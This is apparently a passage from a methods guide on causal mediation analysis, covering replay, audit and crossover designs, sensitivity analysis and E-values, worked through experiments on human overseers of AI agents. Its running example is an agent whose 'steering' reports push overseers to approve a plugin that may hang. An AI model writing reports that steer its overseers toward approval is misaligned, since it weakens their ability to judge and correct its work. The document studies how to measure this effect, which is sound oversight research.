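Replay can also work in the opposite direction, with the AI's output as the mediator and a person's response as the outcome. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses it to compare language models when users choose their own model. A reader who likes concise summaries may choose a concise model and also rate it highly. Average ratings in the logs would then partly reflect who chose each model.

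Their method combines two sources of data. Researchers rerun each model on saved contexts to find out what it would have written. A small trial that assigns models at random then shows how people rate each kind of output in each context. If r(x, m) is the average rating in the trial for output m in context x, the value of model a in that context is

q(x, a) = average of r(x, M) over the outputs M that model a produces in context x.

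For the plugin, the outcome is approval. Suppose that, in replays of saved tasks, one agent writes a steering report 80% of the time and another does so 30% of the time, with both writing neutral reports otherwise. The earlier experiment found approval rates of 62% for steering reports and 26% for neutral ones. If those rates apply to all the tasks, overseers would approve 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 26% ≈ 55% of the first agent's work and 37% of the second's. Researchers could make this comparison for a new agent before any overseer had used it.

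Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the method gives the correct causal values under five assumptions:

1. The trial assigns models at random.
2. The replay reproduces what each model would really have written, and it yields only outputs that could also occur in the trial. If an agent began attaching screenshots to its reports, the trial would contain no approval rate for them.
3. People with the same hidden characteristics respond to the same output in the same context in the same way, in the logs, in the trial and after deployment.
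4. Once the context and the model are given, the user's hidden characteristics do not affect the output.
5. The contexts in the trial come from the same population as the contexts that the researchers want to draw conclusions about.

The causal diagram also assumes full mediation, so the choice of model affects the overseer's response only through the model's output. This assumption would fail if the overseer recognised the agent's name and trusted the company behind it, unless the trial and the replay both hid the name.

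The proof does not use the logs, but they can make the estimates more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six estimators, most of which use the logs, and none did best in every test. When the trial is small, large logs can reduce random error, but they can also bring back the bias that the trial was meant to remove.

The fourth assumption limits the method to a single round with a system that keeps no memory of the user. Jin and Syrgkanis state that this assumption generally fails when people and models interact repeatedly. For example, a wary overseer asks harder questions in the first round, so the agent's second report depends on the overseer's wariness as well as the task.

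## Designs and tests that need weaker assumptions

Replay works when the mediator is text that software can carry out. If the mediator is the overseer's belief that the plugin is safe, researchers can only measure the belief, try to change it, or change the report that produced it. Each approach can support some conclusions without assuming sequential ignorability, which means that belief is as good as random among similar overseers who read the same report.

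### What a change in belief shows

Blackwell and colleagues proved that an intermediate outcome test, which checks whether a treatment changed a mediator, does not establish an indirect effect. One of their examples is a field experiment in Chile, where researchers sent some students on a tour of a museum about the victims of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. These students reported stronger emotions and more support for democratic institutions than the others, and the experimenters took emotion to be an important pathway. But the tour might have stirred the students' emotions and separately changed their political views, for example by teaching them facts.

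The plugin experiment has the same gap. For a single overseer, the indirect effect with report a held fixed is

[M(1) − M(0)] × [Y(a, 1) − Y(a, 0)].

The left bracket is the report's effect on this person's belief, and the right bracket is the belief's effect on this person's instruction. The average indirect effect is the average across people of the product of the two brackets, but an ordinary trial can estimate only the average of the left bracket.

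Knowing the average of the right bracket as well would not be enough. Suppose that 40 of 100 overseers believe the plugin is safe only if they read the steering report. If they doubt it is safe, they approve it to see what breaks, and if they believe it is safe, they ask for more features first. The other 60 approve the plugin if they believe it is safe and not otherwise, but neither report changes their beliefs. The steering report then raises belief by 40 points, and belief raises approval by 20 points on average (60 − 40). Yet the indirect effect is −40 points, because the report changes the beliefs of only the 40 overseers who withhold approval when they believe the plugin is safe.

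Imai and colleagues raise this problem for the "causal chain" approach, in which one experiment shows that the treatment changes the mediator and another shows that the mediator changes the outcome. Blackwell and colleagues prove that an intermediate outcome test cannot establish the sign of the indirect effect, even if researchers assume that the mediator's average effect is positive.

Researchers can make the test informative by adding the assumption that the report never moves different people's beliefs in opposite directions. If average belief then stays the same, nobody's belief has changed, which rules out an indirect effect through belief. If average belief changes by 30 points, the indirect effect can be at most 30 points in either direction. Blackwell and colleagues suggest checking the assumption with causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for groups with different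 effects.

To conclude that belief raised approvals, researchers must make an assumption about how the two bracketed effects are related. It is enough to assume that belief makes people more likely to approve on average, and that the size of this effect is unrelated to how much the report changes a person's belief. The average product of the two effects then equals the product of their averages.

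Alternatively, researchers can assume that the report never lowers belief and that belief never makes anyone less willing to approve. This rules out a negative indirect effect, but the effect could still be zero if everyone the report convinced ignores that belief when giving instructions. Researchers must therefore also assume that some of the people it convinced act on their belief, and randomising the report doesn't guarantee any of these three assumptions.

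### A test of full mediation

An ordinary trial can more easily show that belief is not the whole explanation. Full mediation is the hypothesis that the report affects the instruction only through belief, so that Y(1, m) = Y(0, m) for every overseer and every belief m. The economists Soonwoo Kwon and Jonathan Roth developed a test of this hypothesis in *Testing Mechanisms* (revised February 2026).

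The test compares how often each combination of belief and instruction occurs after each report. In the worked example, the shares are as follows.

| Belief and instruction | Neutral report | Steering report |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it is safe and approves | 20% | 56% |
| Believes it is safe but does not approve | 20% | 14% |
| Does not believe it is safe but approves | 6% | 6% |
| Does not believe it is safe and does not approve | 54% | 24% |

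If the steering report never lowers anyone's belief in safety, the 20% who believe the neutral report but withhold approval would also believe the steering report. If the report affected approval only through belief, they would still withhold it. Newly convinced overseers might join them, so the share of all overseers who believe the report but withhold approval could rise under the steering report, but not fall.

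In the example it falls from 20% to 14%, which cannot happen under full mediation. At least 6% of all overseers must therefore have approved because of the steering report without any change in belief. They all belong to the 40% who would believe the change is safe after either report, so the steering report led at least 15% of that group (0.06/0.40) to approve in some way other than by changing their belief.

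This argument doesn't require sequential ignorability. The conclusion would hold even if trust or fatigue affected both belief and approval, because the test follows a group whose belief stays the same instead of comparing believers with non-believers. However, the weaker assumptions give a less precise answer. They imply only that the steering report raised approval in this group from 50% to between 65% and 100%, whereas sequential ignorability would imply a rise to 80%.

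The method comes from research on instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable, such as a random assignment, that affects the outcome only through one other variable. If full mediation holds, the randomly assigned report is a valid instrument for the effect of belief on approval. Economists already had tests for invalid instruments, which Kwon and Roth adapt and extend to study mechanisms.

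Kwon and Roth apply the test to an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimated how many other men accepted women working outside the home. Researchers corrected this impression for a random group. These men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-search service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied for jobs. The test rejects the hypothesis that the sign-ups fully explain the effect on job applications (p = 0.02). Kwon and Roth estimate that the information affected the job applications of at least 11% of the women whose husbands would not have signed them up either way.

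The assumption that the steering report never lowers belief need not hold exactly. If the report lowers belief for a share d of overseers, the lower bound in the example becomes 6% − d, so there is still evidence against full mediation as long as d is below 6%.

How researchers record belief matters more. An overseer who ticks "safe" after either report might be 60% sure after the neutral one and 95% sure after the steering one. If that extra confidence changed the overseer's instruction, the test would count the change as evidence of a route other than belief, even though belief caused it. Kwon and Roth propose setting a limit on how many people such changes within a category could affect. If changes in confidence could have altered the instructions of 15% of those who tick "safe" both times, the example would no longer contradict full mediation through belief. Recording belief in several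 levels reduces this problem.

The test also needs many participants. With 100 overseers in each arm, a fall from 20% to 14% could easily be due to chance, and researchers would need roughly 500 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a very large trial would be uninformative if the neutral report convinced nobody and the steering report convinced everyone, because no overseer would then hold the same belief whichever report they read.

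Passing the test does not establish full mediation. Kwon and Roth also examine a therapy programme for mothers that increased their control over money. The programme's evaluators had suggested two mechanisms, a grandmother living in the home and a better relationship with the husband. The test rejects each alone as the full explanation but does not reject the two together (p = 0.65). Even so, the point estimate is that some other mechanism affected at least 7% of the women for whom neither factor changed. Researchers could similarly test whether belief in safety and a feeling of pressure jointly explain the overseers' approvals.

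### Setting the belief with an audit

The ordinary trial is not enough to estimate how much of the effect runs through belief. Imai and colleagues propose a parallel design, which adds a trial in which researchers set the mediator themselves.

1. Researchers randomly divide the overseers between a report trial and an audit trial.
2. In the report trial, they randomly assign the steering or neutral report, ask each overseer whether the change is safe, and record the instruction.
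3. In the audit trial, they randomly assign a report and, independently, a verified audit result. An engineer has run the plugin in OpenCode itself, and it either started or hung. The researchers then record the instruction.

Researchers can make the audits truthful by preparing a working and a faulty version of the plugin that both pass the test with the mock client. The same two reports then describe either version accurately.

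The audit trial prevents confounding between belief and instruction. In the earlier example, general trust made an irrelevant belief look influential. If the same overseers were in an audit trial, 26% would approve after the neutral report and 62% after the steering report, whatever the audit found, so researchers would see that belief made no difference on average.

To calculate the indirect effect exactly, researchers must also assume that the report changes each overseer's instruction by the same amount whatever that overseer believes. The indirect effect is then the total effect minus the direct effect in the audit trial. In the example with trust, this gives 36 − 36 = 0, which is correct.

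This assumption is false in the original worked example, and the audit trial would show that, because the steering report would add 10 points after a failed audit and 30 after a successful one. A researcher who used the formula anyway would get an indirect effect of 16 points if half of the audits succeeded and 10 points if four fifths did. But equal direct effects after both audit results would not prove the assumption, because it must hold for each person. Imai and colleagues describe a population in which the assumption holds only on average and the formula gives zero, while the true indirect effect is 100 points.

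Researchers who reject this assumption can still calculate the range of indirect effects consistent with the data. The table assumes that overseers in the audit trial approve at the same rates as overseers in the worked example who have the same report and belief.

| Data and assumptions | Report-first indirect effect (points) | Belief-first indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Report trial only | −38 to +62 | −26 to +74 |
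| Report trial, if steering never lowers belief | −14 to +30 | −6 to +30 |
| Report and audit trials | +2 to +42 | −6 to +34 |
| Both trials, if steering never lowers belief | +2 to +30 | −6 to +30 |

The report trial alone cannot determine the sign of either effect. Adding the audit trial shows that the report-first effect is positive, but the range remains wide because no audit can test the cross-world assumption.

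Guanglei Hong, commenting on the paper, suggested a way to get a single figure that allows the report and the belief to interact. Researchers use the report trial to predict each overseer's belief from background variables, then assign audit results with matching probabilities and reweight the outcomes. In the worked example, this gives an approval rate of 44% for steering reports combined with neutral-report beliefs. The procedure draws beliefs from those of similar people, so it estimates an interventional effect. This equals the natural effect only if the cross-world assumption holds among similar people.

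Researchers with a limited budget can estimate in advance which experiments or assumptions would help most. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) ranks possible experiments by how much each is guaranteed to narrow the range of possible effects, whatever its result. The method can also count defensible assumptions against the budget, so a researcher could compare paying for an audit trial with assuming that steering never lowers belief. In one of the paper's small examples, either of two experiments is guaranteed to narrow the range from 60 points to 50, and running both is guaranteed to narrow it to 40.

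### Why an audited belief may be different

The parallel design assumes consistency, which means that a belief must affect the overseer's instructions in the same way whether it came from an audit or the overseer formed it alone. Imai and colleagues say that without this condition the audit trial provides no information about the mechanism. Several statisticians found the condition hard to accept in comments printed with the paper. David Draper imagined a contraceptive pill for men, and called it "foolhardy" to assume that a man who chose to take it would seek as many sexual partners as one assigned to take it by researchers.

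An audit could change the overseer's instruction in several ways that the agent's report does not. A successful run in OpenCode may convince them more than a confident report would. The overseer could also cite the audit in their defence if the program later hangs, so they might approve more readily without feeling any surer. A failed audit makes the steering report look careless, and the overseer may say "stop" because they no longer trust the agent with anything.

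In their comment on the paper, Thomas Richardson and James Robins suggested a partial check, which is to compare approval among people who reached a belief by themselves with approval among people given that belief. In the example with trust, 67% of those who believe the steering report in the report trial approve, compared with 62% of those who read it alongside a successful audit. A gap like this means either that something else affects both belief and approval or that the audit has effects of its own, and the comparison can't show which.

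The audit trial is still useful even if audited beliefs are different, because it estimates how much a successful or failed audit changes instructions after each report. A company needs to know this before deciding whether to pay for audits.

### Nudging the belief instead

A gentler intervention may produce beliefs more like those people form on their own. In the parallel encouragement design, researchers try to shift the mediator rather than set it to a particular value. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) describes this as a 2 × 3 experiment. For the plugin, researchers would randomly assign one of the two reports and, separately, a nudge towards believing that the change is safe, a nudge away from that belief, or no nudge. They would then measure belief and record the instruction. Both nudges could be true notes. The first might be that the mock client has caught most startup faults in the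 past, and the second that it once missed a serious one.

The nudges must affect instructions only through belief and must not push anyone's belief opposite to the intended direction. Imai and colleagues discuss an exercise in which people write about a frightening event to make them more anxious. Writing about fear can relieve it, so the exercise might calm some of them. Similarly, an unexpected reassurance about the mock client might make a wary overseer more suspicious.

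This design gives one range for the indirect effect among all overseers and another for the effect among "compliers", the people whose belief at least one nudge would change in the intended direction. Imai and colleagues compared the designs on a simulated population based on an experiment about news stories and attitudes to immigration, with anxiety as the mediator. The true indirect effect in this population, with the treatment held fixed, was 30 points.

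| Design | Range for the indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trial | −17.5 to +82.5 |
| Parallel design | +9 to +69 |
| Parallel encouragement design | +3 to +72 |

Encouragement therefore lost little precision compared with setting the mediator directly. However, these ranges leave out sampling error, and a weak nudge would change few people's beliefs. The compliers, whose beliefs the nudge does change, may not be the people whom the agent's report persuades. Carlo Berzuini adds that they may not be a stable group, since someone who responds to a nudge today might not respond tomorrow.

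### Observing each overseer twice

In the crossover design, researchers try to produce the cross-world outcome itself. They randomly assign a report, measure the overseer's belief and record the instruction. Later they give the same person the other report while holding the belief at its earlier value. For example, an overseer who believed a neutral report would next read a steering report about a similar plugin, together with a successful audit. Their second instruction would be an observation of Y(1, M(0)).

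If the design worked perfectly in the worked example, 44% of overseers who started with the neutral report and 38% of those who started with the steering report would approve in the second round. These rates give the same indirect effects as the mediation formula, but researchers would not have to assume that belief is as good as randomly assigned or that it doesn't interact with the report.

Researchers would need to assume that the first round does not affect the second, and that an audited belief has the same effect as one the overseer formed alone. Both assumptions need to hold only on average. An overseer who has read a cautious report may find the next one suspiciously confident, so researchers should use different plugins and leave time between the rounds. They can also give some overseers the second report without any audit. If approval in this group differs from the 62% or 26% found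 in the first round, the first report has probably influenced the second instruction.

The crossover design is most convincing when researchers do not have to change anything inside a person. Imai and colleagues suggest taking real résumés from Black job applicants, replacing only the names with ones that sound white, and sending the two versions to different employers. The applicant's qualifications stay the same, as a saved instruction does in a replay, but an overseer's belief is harder to preserve.

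Researchers can also use nudges in the second round, in a crossover encouragement design. A random half of the overseers receive information that encourages them to keep their earlier belief, and the others receive none. Imai and colleagues prove that this design identifies the average indirect effect among "pliable" people, whose belief would change with the report unless they were nudged. The proof assumes that nudges never backfire, that they affect the instruction only through belief, and that the first round does not influence the second.

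Pliable overseers are a more relevant group than the compliers of the parallel encouragement design. The report can have an indirect effect only on people whose belief depends on it, and this is true of all pliable overseers. In the worked example, if the steering report never lowers belief, the pliable overseers are among the 30% whom it convinces. An average indirect effect of 18 points across all overseers means an average of 60 points within that 30%, but the pliable ones may respond more or less strongly than the rest of that group.

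### Adding and removing parts of the report

John Bullock and Donald Green doubt that any of these designs will yield convincing estimates of indirect effects in the social sciences. In their comment on Imai and colleagues, they argue that researchers cannot observe beliefs and feelings directly, and can rarely change one without changing others. The way a person answers surveys may also distort measurements of both the mediator and the outcome. They prefer to estimate the effects of the treatment and of changes in the mediator, without dividing the total effect between routes.

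In *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (2021), Bullock and Green criticise the regression approach to mediation, which remains standard in psychology. They write that statisticians have objected to its implausible assumptions for decades, but psychologists have largely ignored these objections. Bullock and Green propose implicit-mediation analysis instead, in which researchers add and remove features of the treatment that should affect some mediators but not others.

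For the plugin, the features could be the safety claim, the request considered earlier, and a remark that colleagues are waiting. Including or omitting each one gives eight versions, which researchers can assign at random. Comparing approval rates shows what each feature contributes, including how much more effective the request is when the safety claim is present. The researchers don't have to ask overseers about their beliefs, which could itself make them more careful. A company can act on the results directly by removing the most influential wording.

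Blackwell and colleagues point out that, with this approach, explaining why a part works still requires an assumption. As with separable effects, each part must act only through its own route. Suppose this fails, and a report containing only the request raises belief in safety from 40% to 50%. If the approval rates in the worked example apply, 50% would approve instead of 44%. The request would then add 24 points to approval, 6 of them through belief. Researchers can check whether the request changes belief by asking a separate random group about safety after each version, so that the question cannot affect the instructions they are studying.

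In another comment on Imai and colleagues, Vanessa Didelez compares such designs to drug trials with a placebo. Patients who take a placebo expect the same benefits as those who take the drug, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the active ingredient. The design fails if side effects reveal who received the drug. Removing part of a report can fail similarly, because an overseer used to seeing a safety claim may notice its absence and conclude that the agent has doubts.

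In response to the debate, David MacKinnon argued that researchers establish a mechanism through a series of studies that test different predictions, not through one experiment, however well designed. Trials that change the report and trials that add an audit complement each other because they have different weaknesses. If approvals fell both when researchers removed the safety claim and when an audit contradicted it, the two results together would make belief a more credible route than either would alone.

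## Sensitivity analysis

In the worked example, an ordinary trial of the two reports gives a report-first indirect effect of 18 points if researchers assume sequential ignorability, but with random assignment alone the effect could be anywhere from −38 to +62 points. Sensitivity analysis considers limited violations of that assumption. Researchers suppose that an unmeasured trait, such as fatigue, affects both the belief and the instruction, and they calculate how strong its influence would have to be to reduce the indirect effect to zero. This strength is called the tipping value, and a stronger influence would reverse the effect.

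### Correlated errors

In their 2010 paper, Imai and colleagues give a method for linear models. It uses three equations:

Y = α₁ + β₁A + ε₁

M = α₂ + β₂A + ε₂

Y = α₃ + β₃A + γM + ε₃

Here β₁ is the total effect, β₂ is the effect of the report on the belief, and γ is the effect of the belief on the instruction. The errors ε stand for everything else that makes overseers differ. If fatigue makes overseers more willing to believe and more willing to approve, ε₂ and ε₃ tend to rise together. The sensitivity parameter is their correlation, ρ = Corr(ε₂, ε₃), which is zero under sequential ignorability.

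No data set reveals ρ. Fitting the third equation by least squares makes its residuals uncorrelated with belief, whatever the true errors do. Imai and colleagues prove that the data are compatible with every ρ between −1 and 1, and hence with an indirect effect of any size. But once a researcher supposes a value for ρ, the indirect effect follows:

indirect effect = (β₂σ₁/σ₂) × [ρ̃ − ρ√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))].

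In this formula, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of ε₁ and ε₂, and ρ̃ is the correlation between ε₁ and ε₂. Researchers can estimate all three from the first two equations, where random assignment prevents confounding. Substituting the second equation into the third gives ε₁ = γε₂ + ε₃, so ρ̃, the correlation between belief and instruction within each arm, reflects both the effect of belief and the hidden common cause. The formula isolates the effect of belief by subtracting the contribution of the common cause.

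Suppose researchers score belief and willingness to deploy on continuous scales and find β₂ = 0.5, σ₁ = σ₂ = 1 and ρ̃ = 0.3.

| Supposed ρ | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.13 |

In this model, the effect is zero exactly when ρ = ρ̃, which here is 0.3. A negative ρ would mean the ordinary estimate is too small. This could happen if experts are harder to convince but more willing to deploy at a given level of belief.

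Imai and colleagues applied the method to the experiment on news coverage of a Ku Klux Klan rally. The estimated indirect effect through concern for public order was −0.51 on a seven-point tolerance scale, and this estimate would be zero at ρ = −0.68. With sampling error included, the 95% interval reached zero at ρ = −0.49, so a fair summary includes both values of ρ. Conservative ideology, the confounder they suspected, would probably make ρ positive and the true effect more negative than the estimate.

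Tipping values can be far lower. In *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire-Related Changes* (2026), a study of where Australian doctors work after bushfires, the indirect effects crossed zero at a ρ of about 0.10. Their confidence intervals included zero even assuming no confounding.

A correlation between errors is hard to picture, so Imai and colleagues also express it as explained variance. If one unmeasured trait causes the whole correlation, then

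ρ² = R²_M × R²_Y,

where R²_M is the share of the leftover variance in belief that the trait explains, and R²_Y is its share of the leftover variance in the instruction. A tipping value of 0.3 requires a product of 0.09. A trait that explains 30% of each would be enough, as would one that explains 10% of one and 90% of the other. A trait that explains less than 9% of either could not remove the effect.

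For the plugin, belief and approval are both yes-or-no variables. Treating them as numbers in a linear model with equal arms gives a tipping value of about 0.51, but this is only a rough guide because the model ignores the interaction between report and belief. *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* describes a better method for two yes-or-no variables. It has one parameter for how strongly the hidden trait affects the outcome, one for the trait's link with the mediator in the control arm, and one for how much the treatment changes that link. *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (2026) also allows a different ρ in each arm, and doesn't require the errors to follow a particular distribution. Letting ρ differ between arms is an improvement for studies of overseers, since fatigue may matter more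 when a report presses for approval.

### Bias formulas

Tyler VanderWeele's approach starts from the trait itself. The formulas in VanderWeele (2010), *Bias Formulas for Sensitivity Analysis for Direct and Indirect Effects*, give the error that a given confounder would cause. In the simplest case, with one yes-or-no trait and the report-first order, the error in the direct effect is

Σₘ gₘ × dₘ × P(M = m | A = 0).

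Here gₘ is the difference in approval between overseers with and without the trait, among those who read the steering report and hold belief m. Among overseers who hold belief m, dₘ is the share with the trait in the steering arm minus the share in the neutral arm. Because dₘ compares only overseers who hold the same belief, it can differ from zero even in a randomised trial. The indirect effect is wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction.

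The formula accounts for all of the false indirect effect in the earlier example, where belief had no effect on approval. After the steering report, trusting overseers approve 32 points more often than wary ones, whether or not they believe the change is safe. Among those who believe it is safe, 64% are trusting after the steering report and 75% after the neutral one; among those who do not, the shares are 17% and 33%. The error is therefore 0.32 × (0.4 × −0.107 + 0.6 × −0.167) = −0.046. The estimated direct effect is 4.6 points too low and the estimated indirect effect 4.6 points too high.

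Researchers who can't specify every term can use a simpler bound from *MediPFN* (2026). If G and D are the largest gₘ and dₘ in absolute value, the error is at most G × D. In the example, the bound is 0.32 × 0.167, or 5.3 points. A trait would have to be much stronger to remove the 18-point indirect effect in the main worked example. For instance, it could raise approval by 60 points and be 30 points more common in one arm than in the other among people with the same belief.

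The bias formulas also detect bias that ρ misses. In the example about deference, the trait affected belief only after the neutral report and approval only after the steering report, so it created no correlation between the errors in either arm. An analyst who knew that ρ was exactly zero would still report an indirect effect of 18 points. In the bias formula, g is 30 points among believers (95% against 65%) and d is −25 points (50% against 75%). With 40% believing the neutral report, the error is −3 points, which gives the correct indirect effect of 15.

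If nobody randomised the reports, as in ordinary logs, the total effect needs a sensitivity analysis too. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?* uses a product of the same form for both analyses, and subtracts it from both the estimate and the confidence interval. *Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for the Baron–Kenny Approach to Mediation with Unmeasured Confounding* extends the regression approach to data in which neither the treatment nor the mediator is randomised.

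### E-values

Many health researchers prefer a single number. On a ratio scale, the report-first indirect effect in the worked example is 62%/44% = 1.41. In *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, Peng Ding and VanderWeele describe a hidden confounder by two ratios. The first, R₁, is the largest factor by which it multiplies the chance of approval at a given belief after the steering report. The second, R₂, is the largest factor by which it is more common in one arm than in the other among people with the same belief. They prove that confounding cannot distort the effect by a factor of more than

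R₁R₂/(R₁ + R₂ − 1).

The proof requires no model of the confounder, which can be a single trait or many. Setting R₁ and R₂ equal and solving for the value that would explain away an estimated ratio R gives

E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

Louisa Smith and VanderWeele call this the mediational E-value. For R = 1.41 it is about 2.17.

*The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older workers in Germany, shows how researchers usually report an E-value. Among women, an unmeasured confounder with risk ratios of 1.92 for both the mediators and physical health could explain away the indirect effect, "but weaker confounding could not". Risk ratios of 1.67 could shift the confidence interval to include no effect.

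A confounder below the E-value on one ratio can still explain away the effect if it is far enough above it on the other. For the plugin, if R₂ is only 1.5, R₁ must be at least about 7.8. R₂ measures the trait's imbalance between arms among people with the same belief, which is usually smaller than the link between the trait and the belief. To reach 2.17 on R₂, a trait therefore usually needs a link with the belief stronger than 2.17.

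The choice of scale can change how robust a result seems. *Application of an analytical framework for multivariate mediation analysis of environmental data* reports both kinds of figure for one indirect effect. The variance shares would have to multiply to 0.187, or about 43% on each side if they are equal, which sounds demanding. The E-value was 1.55, and only 1.15 for the confidence limit, which makes the same effect seem fragile.

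### Confounders that the report creates

All of these methods assume that the confounder existed before anyone read a report, so they do not cover urgency that the steering report creates. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (2024) lists two extensions that cover such confounders, both with free software. Imai and Yamamoto's extension builds on the ρ method, and VanderWeele and Chiba's applies to natural effects on both the difference and the ratio scale.

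A researcher can allow for such confounders by specifying the size of the error they cause, without identifying them. The mediation formula uses the approval rate of people who hold belief m after the steering report. It should use the rate at which people who hold belief m after the *neutral* report would approve if they had read the steering report and still held that belief. Call the first rate minus the second the gap. With a randomised report, the true indirect effect is 18 points plus the average gap, weighted by how common each belief is after the neutral report. If the average gap is within 10 points of zero, the effect is between 8 and 28 points, and it is zero only if the average gap is −18 points.

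This covers urgency, deference and trust, but nobody can observe the second rate, so choosing a plausible gap is difficult. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (Ohnishi and Li, 2026) offers a way to tie that choice to the data. It splits the gap into a part from each arm and bounds each part by √(v(k − 1)), where v is the variance in approval that comes from the hidden trait. The value k limits how much more common any type of overseer can be among people with a given belief than in the arm as a whole.

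After the steering report, the variance in approval is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at either belief. If the trait accounts for a tenth of that in both arms, v = 0.016. With k = 1.25, each part is at most 6.3 points, and the indirect effect is at least 5 points. With k = 1.5, the two parts could total 17.9 points, almost exactly enough to remove the effect. Previously, such bounds existed only for ratios. Ohnishi and Li also argue against merging v and k into one robustness score, because readers could not then tell which one the conclusion depends on.

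Two other recent methods apply to treatment-induced confounders. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* (2025) extends the bias formulas to interventional effects, so researchers who measured urgency and adjusted for it can still assess bias from other hidden causes. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) instead uses proxies, measured variables that reflect the hidden one. For urgency, these might be reading speed and the number of typing errors. The method depends on expert judgement that the proxies are valid, and it does not handle cases where there is also an unmeasured confounder from before the treatment.

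| Method | What researchers must suppose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, or explained variance | One correlation, or one for each arm | Confounders the report creates; traits such as deference that affect belief in one arm and approval in the other |
| Bias formulas | The trait's effect on approval and its imbalance between arms | Confounders the report creates, unless extended |
| Mediational E-value | Two ratios, usually set equal | Confounders the report creates |
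| Specified gap | The gap in approval at each belief | No type of confounder, but the data give little help in choosing the gap |

None of these methods allows for errors in measuring the belief.

### Judging whether a tipping value is plausible

Whether a tipping value of 0.3 or 2.17 is large depends on what the overseers are like, so researchers compare it with variables they did measure, such as prior trust or expertise.

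Suppose the tipping value of 0.3 comes from equations that already adjust for prior trust, and that trust explains 10% of the variance in belief and 8% of the variance in the instruction, in each case out of the variance that the other variables leave unexplained. A hidden trait of the same strength would produce a ρ of √(0.10 × 0.08) ≈ 0.09, and the indirect effect would fall from 0.15 to about 0.11. To remove the effect, a trait would have to explain about 3.4 times as much of the variance in both belief and the instruction as trust does. This is fairly reassuring if trust is the strongest influence anyone has proposed.

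A more direct comparison leaves out each measured variable in turn and measures how far the estimate moves. *Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity and adolescent mental health* (2025) does this, then subtracts the resulting bias from the original estimate. In the example where belief has no effect, leaving out trust moves the report-first indirect effect from 0 to 4.6 points. If leaving out trust had the same effect in the main experiment, and a hidden trait caused as much bias, the corrected estimate would be about 13 points instead of 18.

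The weakness of both comparisons is that they assume hidden confounders resemble measured ones. Researchers measure what a questionnaire captures easily, so they may have recorded the overseer's years of experience, which hardly matters, and missed the overseer's wish to finish quickly. If the measured confounders have little effect, using them as a benchmark makes even a fragile result look robust.

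The comparison can also depend on how much variance we assume a complete model could explain. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, pairs of employees who followed a structured protocol for using AI wrote lower-scoring documents. To explain away this difference, unmeasured factors would have to be 3.67 times as important as document length if a complete model could explain only 1.3 times as much variance as the paper's model did, but only 0.65 times as important if it could explain all of the variance. The same result therefore looks robust under the first assumption and fragile under the second. Document length was also a poor benchmark, because the protocol itself could change it.

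### High and low tipping values

A high tipping value does not prove that the analysis has identified the indirect effect. In the linear model, the tipping value is ρ̃, the correlation between belief and instruction within arms, and hidden confounding can contribute to this correlation. Suppose belief has no effect and fatigue alone produces a correlation of 0.6. The true ρ and the tipping value are then both 0.6, and the study would look more robust than one with a real effect and a tipping value of 0.3. Only knowledge from outside the data, such as the benchmarks above, can distinguish the two cases.

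A low tipping value means that the trial does not support a confident estimate of how much of the influence ran through this belief. It does not show that influence was absent, because the 36-point total effect comes from random assignment, and no confounder of belief and instruction can reduce it. The steering may have worked by another route, or a hidden trait may be masking a larger indirect effect, which would happen if ρ were negative.

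### What to fix in advance and what to report

With so many scales, benchmarks and ranges available, a researcher who chooses after seeing the results can nearly always find a reassuring combination. For the plugin experiment, the public plan should therefore state:

1. the effect, the order of change and the scale, such as the report-first indirect effect in percentage points;
2. the hidden causes that the researchers most suspect, and the direction in which each would push the estimate;
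3. the method, the range of values to try, the benchmark variables and any assumption that the benchmark needs;
4. the result that would lead the researchers to call the indirect effect fragile.

*A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies* (Lee, Cashin et al., 2021) sets a minimum reporting standard, AGReMA, developed with a panel of 19 experts. Its 25 items include the causal assumptions, the sensitivity analyses and their results, and any registered plan and departures from it. The explanatory notes suggest naming the unmeasured confounders that the researchers consider important. Researchers without a registered plan should say that their mediation analysis is exploratory.

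AGReMA also has a nine-item short form for papers in which mediation is a secondary question, but it omits sensitivity analysis. Most trials of AI oversight will fit the short form because their main result is the total effect, but they should still report a sensitivity analysis. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* (2022) examined 50 studies that used mediation analysis, and only seven included any sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding.

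The results should show the estimate over the whole range, in both directions, with tipping values for the estimate and for the nearer confidence limit. For the plugin, the authors might write that the indirect effect is 18 points if no hidden trait affects both belief and approval, and about 13 points if one distorts the estimate as much as general trust would. They should add that neither figure accounts for any urgency that the steering report itself created.

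## Repeated exchanges between overseer and AI

Supervising an agent usually takes several exchanges. The overseer's first instruction changes what the agent does next, and therefore what it writes in its second report. The first report may still affect how the overseer reads the second.

Suppose the agent acts on the overseer's reply to the first report on the plugin, then writes a second report proposing an update. If the overseer asked for a test in OpenCode, the second report gives the result, which may be that the program hung. If the overseer said "deploy", the second report contains no such result. The outcome is now whether the overseer's second instruction approves the update without review.

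```
First report → Belief* → First instruction → Second report → Second instruction
                  │                                                  ↑
                  └──────────────────────────────────────────────────┘

* treatment-induced confounder
```

The first report can also change the first instruction without changing the belief, for example by pressing for approval.

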